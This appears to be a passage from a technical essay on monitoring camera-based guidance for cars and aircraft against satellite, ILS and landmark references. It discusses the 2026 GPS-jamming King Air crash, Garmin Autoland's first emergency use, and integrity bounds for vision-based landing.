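The system must keep track of which vehicle is which, because the fibre detects vibrations without showing which vehicle caused them. If the system swaps two cars, each receives the other's position, which still looks smooth and believable.

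The degraded state lets the car widen its safety margins before it has to stop, but a monitor should limit how long that state lasts. Once the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the reference can no longer show that the car is in its lane. If the monitor waited for the protection level to become invalid, the car could continue through the whole tunnel without an adequate check.

The rule isn't ready for use because, in the paper's words, the "exact protection computation remains an open requirement". Without a valid protection level, the system can't reliably tell the nominal state from the degraded one. The paper reports no performance tests, and by its account existing work supplies only part of the first of four stages of evidence, the stage that uses recorded data. The proposed reference is also only partly independent, because smoke could blind the roadside cameras and the car's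 camera together, and the system might use learned software to match vehicles.

Its procedure for leaving the tunnel is more immediately useful. When the satellite signal returns, the system compares the gap between the predicted and reported positions with their combined uncertainty. It accepts the satellite position only after several consecutive results pass this test and separate checks of the map, motion and timing also pass. It then gradually gives the satellite position more weight, so that one precise but biased fix can't pull the estimate into another lane.

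### The King Air crash in New Mexico

On 14 May 2026, a Beech C90 King Air air ambulance crashed into a mountain near Lincoln, New Mexico, killing all four people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew had lost GPS about 15 minutes earlier, while the US military was jamming it in the area. The aircraft had no camera-based controller, and investigators have not determined the cause.

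The aircraft left Roswell at about 23:52 to collect a patient from Ruidoso. Just after midnight, a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 ft above their assigned altitude. A pilot replied that they were correcting their altitude, had lost GPS and needed a heading. The controller gave them one, and the pilot asked for a satellite-based approach. The crew then requested the ILS approach instead, because they had no GPS. The controller guided them by radar and asked for the jamming to stop. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, and one had difficulty identifying a ground-based radio aid.

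By 00:07:34 the aircraft's position broadcasts were arriving at their normal rate again. About a minute later, the crew reported that they could see Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them for a visual approach. The sky was clear but moonless, and mountains rising to 10,201 ft (3,109 m) lay between the aircraft and the airport. At about 00:10, a supervisor told the military that the aircraft was on a visual approach and that jamming could resume. The aircraft turned towards the airport and descended. It climbed again shortly before it hit the ground at about 9,950 ft (3,033 m) at 00:15.

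The crew's briefing included a notice of the jamming, which was due to end at 00:29. The notice warned that GPS might be unavailable within 240 nautical miles (444 km) at 10,000 ft, and within 366 nautical miles at 40,000 ft and above. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, says it isn't clear whether the crew, who had less than an hour to prepare, knew about the jamming before take-off.

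The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation capability, which is a narrower claim than saying it caused the crash. In *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026), Funk quotes John Cox, a retired airline pilot, who argues that losing GPS should not by itself lead to the loss of an aircraft. Funk expects the final report in 2027.

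The known facts still help with planning fallbacks. The ILS at Ruidoso didn't need GPS, but the rules prohibited both of the airport's instrument approaches without a local altimeter setting, and the automated weather broadcast was out of service. A visual approach needed neither GPS nor the altimeter setting, but it left the crew responsible for avoiding terrain on a moonless night, when a camera could also have had difficulty seeing a dark mountain. The notices about the jamming and the weather broadcast were available before departure, so an operator planning a camera-guided flight could have ruled out GPS and both instrument approaches as fallbacks.

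## Why not steer by the reference and leave the camera out?

If engineers trust a reference enough to overrule a camera, they could steer by the reference instead, with no neural network to monitor and no alarm thresholds. This objection is right for landing on a clear runway with good radio or satellite guidance, and airliners have landed that way for decades. It is weaker where the reference is too coarse to steer by, and it fails wherever something may be in the way, because a position reference can't detect obstacles.

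### Landing by GPS

Airliners have landed automatically since the late 1960s, but they need very expensive ILS equipment on the ground to do so, according to *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023). According to AOPA's *Unusual Attitude*, airliners can land in zero visibility on a few hundred American runways, while Garmin's Autoland, which steers light aircraft by GPS, can use thousands.

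Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system that anyone on board can start with a button. It also engages automatically if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It selects a runway, flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. The runway must have a GPS approach with lateral and vertical guidance, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*. GPS height isn't accurate enough for the flare, when the aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown. Garmin's Phil Straub told Avionics News (2021) that only a radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, gives the aircraft's exact height above the runway.

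Garmin's Autoland had its first real use on 20 December 2025. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 ft (7,000 m) after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had dropped, so they left the system on and stood ready to take over. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Nobody needed medical treatment, according to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado*.

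Garmin called this the first start-to-finish use in an actual emergency (Muntean and McConnell, 2025, *Airplane lands itself after in-flight emergency, in a first for aviation automation*). The FAA opened an investigation, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*. By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still lists only one recorded real-world activation.

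One success could happen at almost any failure rate. Garmin also made a large number of test landings, but even 3,000 without a failure would show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 fail. That is good enough for an emergency, because if the only pilot has collapsed, even a system that crashed on 1 landing in 100 would save nearly everyone. An airline could not accept that rate, and Franklin (2021) says in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, that the system is neither designed nor approved for normal flights. The long record of ILS autoland is better evidence that aircraft can land routinely without a camera.

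### Overruling takes less trust than steering

A reference can be good enough to overrule the camera without being good enough to steer by, unless the fallback is to steer by the reference. If the fallback is braking or a go-around and only the reference is wrong, the only result is a needless interruption.

Steering by camera and checking it against the satellite position can be safer than steering by satellite alone, even if the camera is less reliable. Suppose the satellite position is dangerously wrong without warning on 1 approach in 100,000, and the camera on 1 in 1,000. If the camera steers and the aircraft goes around whenever the two disagree, it is in danger only when both are wrong at once and in the same direction. If their errors are independent, that happens on at most 1 approach in 100 million, compared with 1 in 100,000 for satellite alone. But the aircraft also has to go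 around on about 1 approach in 1,000.

The calculation gives the same result if steering relies on satellite positioning and the camera is used as the check, so it is a reason to keep the camera but not to steer by it.

### When should the camera steer?

The case for steering by camera is stronger when the reference is coarse. Ordinary satellite positioning, for example, can show that an aircraft is approaching the wrong runway, but it isn't accurate enough to keep a car in its lane.

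Landing height is a less convincing example. At the FAA's worst station, GPS height was within 5.67 m of the true height 95 per cent of the time. An error of that size would make an airliner descending at 3.6 m/s start its flare up to 1.6 seconds early or late. But a radar altimeter solves this problem for about $10,000, by Straub's 2021 estimate, and engineers can certify it by ordinary means. A camera may not solve it. Shoouri and colleagues chose vision partly because GPS height is too imprecise, but their camera's height estimates were also less reliable, so they used a barometer for height.

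Another reason to use a camera is that references don't cover every place a vehicle goes. ILS guidance doesn't extend to taxiways, satellite signals don't reach into tunnels, and floor codes stop at the end of the marked route. A camera can continue past these points, but the reference can't be used to check it there. A camera-based controller therefore makes the most sense where there is no fine reference but there is a usable coarse one, such as on a taxiway under open sky.

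Shoouri and colleagues want automatic landing at small airports that have no instrument approach. Satellite guidance already serves many small airports because it needs no transmitters at the runway, and the camera is unnecessary wherever a suitable satellite approach exists. Vision is useful at the remaining airports and during satellite interference, but it needs preparation too. Shoouri and colleagues' system requires the coordinates of the runway corners and reference images with the runway's landmarks marked by hand. They tested it only in a flight simulator, over the last 800 m of the approach.

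No reference in this comparison can detect a vehicle on the runway. Autoland avoids known terrain and weather, but Franklin notes that it can't act on controllers' instructions. Routine flights can't depend on as much help as controllers gave the King Air in Colorado. They kept other aircraft away, cleared it to land on any runway, and expected the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes afterwards.

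A camera that looks for obstacles on a runway can trigger a go-around without steering the aircraft. A car often has to steer around a parked van or a closed lane, so its path has to depend partly on a camera or another sensor that detects its surroundings.

| Reference | What it can steer without a camera | Where a camera can still help with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite approach with a radar altimeter | A landing | Runways with no such approach, or during interference |
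| Category III ILS | A landing and the roll along the runway | Taxiways and runways without ILS |
| RTK under open sky | A tractor in a field or a vehicle in a yard | Near buildings and trees, or after corrections stop |
| Floor codes or magnets | A vehicle on a marked route | Anywhere off that route |
| Ordinary satellite positioning | An aircraft between airports | Landing, taxiing and keeping to a lane |

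Every row depends on someone or something else keeping the path clear. The table omits surveyed maps because a map can't supply the vehicle's position.

### Landmarks as extra satellites

When an aircraft steers by satellite positioning, a camera can check the satellites. *Vision-Aided RAIM* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) treats landmarks near a runway as additional satellites. Its example is Linzhi Airport in China, where mountains sometimes leave only four GPS satellites in view, one too few for RAIM.

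The camera measures the angle θ between the directions to two landmarks. If the aircraft is m₁ metres from one and m₂ metres from the other, and a survey has put them *d* metres apart, then

m₁² + m₂² − 2m₁m₂·cos θ = d².

Three landmarks form three pairs, and each pair gives one equation. The software solves these equations for the three distances, combines the distances with the satellite pseudoranges, and tests whether all the measurements fit one position.

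Fu and colleagues simulated 100,000 landings with three landmarks, each 100 m from a central point.

| Result | GPS alone | With landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal error, 95% | 8.0 m | 7.1 m |
| Vertical error, 95% | 5.2 m | 4.3 m |
| Horizontal protection level on one landing | 41 m | 12 to 26 m |
| Vertical protection level on one landing | 56 m | 22 to 40 m |
| Chance of detecting a 50 m fault on one satellite | 84.3% | 97.5% |

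The landmarks barely improved accuracy because the camera's distances were much noisier than the satellites'. They improved the protection levels far more, partly because landmarks lie below the aircraft and satellites above it. Both protection levels exceeded the APV-I limits of 40 m and 50 m with GPS alone, but were within those limits when landmarks were added.

The camera isn't fully independent of GPS in this design. At the start of the approach, while many satellites are in view, the software uses the GPS position to correct constant errors in the landmark distances. If a false signal has already shifted that position by 30 m, the correction transfers the shift to the landmark distances. Just after the correction, both sources would give the same wrong position. The method is better suited to faults that begin after that.

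The simulation also left out image processing. Instead, Fu and colleagues added bell-curve noise to the landmarks' positions in the image. They left the probability of a vision fault for later research, and they acknowledge that night, fog, rain and snow could seriously impair the method.

### Bounding the camera's error

A camera used to check satellite positioning needs a bound on its own error. In 2025, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* took a step towards one with its runway-shape test. It applies RAIM's residual test to the four runway corners that the network locates, replacing pseudoranges with the corners' image coordinates and expected satellite errors with the network's predicted uncertainties.

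In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. When the researchers added the same error throughout their validation images, the residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones. They report no detection rate for smaller errors. The stated uncertainties were slightly too small, and the paper suggests increasing them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

The test can detect an error, but it gives no limit on the errors it misses. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues added that limit in August 2026 by deriving protection levels for the camera's pose. They used the slope calculation described earlier, treating a misplaced corner like a faulty satellite.

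The simulated runway is 3 km long and 50 m wide. The network locates the runway's four corners with noise of one pixel in each direction, and the allowed integrity risk is 1 in 100,000. The table gives the bounds at 2 km from the runway.

| Direction | Position and attitude both from the image | Attitude supplied by another sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Along the approach | over 700 m | under 140 m |
| Sideways | 24 to 52 m (range for sideways and vertical) | about 2.5 m |
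| Vertical | 24 to 52 m (range for sideways and vertical) | about 6 m |

Supplying the attitude helps so much because a slight turn of the camera changes the picture in almost the same way as a sideways move. Given the attitude, the software no longer has to separate the two effects. The distance along the approach remains hard to measure because the image of a runway seen nearly head-on changes little as the aircraft moves forward.

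The smaller bounds treat the supplied attitude as exact. With this camera and runway, a heading error of 0.05 degrees would shift the calculated position about 2 m sideways, and the residual test would detect it only about half the time. A usable bound must therefore allow for errors in the attitude sensor.

If the 2.5 m bound held, the camera would be a useful check on satellite positioning. With the satellite scatter of 1.75 m from the earlier example, the alarm threshold would be about 7.8 m. Any sideways satellite error above about 10.3 m, including one caused by false signals, would raise an alarm, except with a probability equal to the camera's integrity risk.

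### An assumed fault rate

These bounds also depend on how often the network badly misplaces a corner. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume, without having measured it, that this happens 1 time in 10,000 for each corner, independently of the others. They say that engineers must establish a limit on this rate for the actual detector before using the bounds in operation.

The assumption matters because four corners are too few to protect against two simultaneous faults when the software estimates the full pose: the two remaining corners give only four image coordinates for six unknowns. Four corners form six pairs, so if each corner is wrong with probability *p*, the chance that two or more are wrong is about 6*p*². At the assumed rate this is 6 in 100 million, which is negligible here. At a rate of 1.3 in 1,000 it would use up the whole allowed risk, and no protection level would be possible.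 ICAO allows a risk of 2 in 10 million for a Category I approach, which would limit the rate to about 1.8 in 10,000, less than twice the assumed value.

Corner faults may not be independent either. A network that misidentifies the runway's far end displaces two corners together, as in the 184 m example. The 2025 paper describes this as a common failure, and the 2026 bounds for four corners don't cover it. More points along the runway edges would help, since five points are enough to cover two faults, and extra points also tighten the bounds. At 1 km from the runway, 30 points reduce the full-pose bound along the approach from over 400 m to under 26 m. But the study used no real images, so it doesn't show whether a network could locate 30 points with one pixel of noise.

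### Which source should yield?

An 8 m difference between the camera and satellite positions doesn't show which is wrong, regardless of which source is used to check the other. Protection levels don't reliably identify the faulty source either, because a fault outside a source's fault model can leave its error bound small.

Engineers can use past fault rates to judge which source is more likely to be wrong. With the earlier rates of 1 in 1,000 for the camera and 1 in 100,000 for the satellites, the camera is at fault in about 99 per cent of large disagreements. If false signals in some region raise the satellite rate to 1 in 100, the camera is at fault only about 1 time in 11, and a fixed rule of trusting the satellites would be wrong the other 10 times.

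With a third source, a system can identify a faulty one if the other two are right. Suppose three sources put the aircraft 0.2 m right, 0.3 m left and 8 m right of the centreline. The middle value is 0.2 m right, so a system that always uses the middle value is unaffected by the bad one. The third source doesn't have to measure everything. Over a runway, a radar altimeter can show which of two conflicting heights is right, although it gives no sideways position.

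Voting fails when two sources share a fault. If each of three independent sources is wrong 1 time in 1,000, at least two are wrong at the same time about 3 times in a million. A common cause that corrupts two of them 1 time in 100,000 would more than quadruple that risk, and the two faulty sources might outvote the good one. At Munich, three localizer receivers gave matching readings because they all received the same distorted signal.

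A system with three sources still needs a rule for disagreements between two. One source may be unavailable, as an ILS is at most small airports, or the vote may already have excluded it. All three may also disagree. While a go-around or braking is safe, the system can do that instead of choosing a source. After touchdown, a go-around may no longer be possible, and the aircraft needs a source to steer by to stay on the runway while it brakes. Engineers have to decide in advance which source to use, based on fault rates for the conditions at that airport.

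Autoland lets a pilot who is able to fly take back control at any time, and in Colorado the crew chose not to. The system's automatic broadcasts announced "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious. It had detected a loss of cabin pressure, which was a good reason to take control but did not show whether the pilots were incapacitated.
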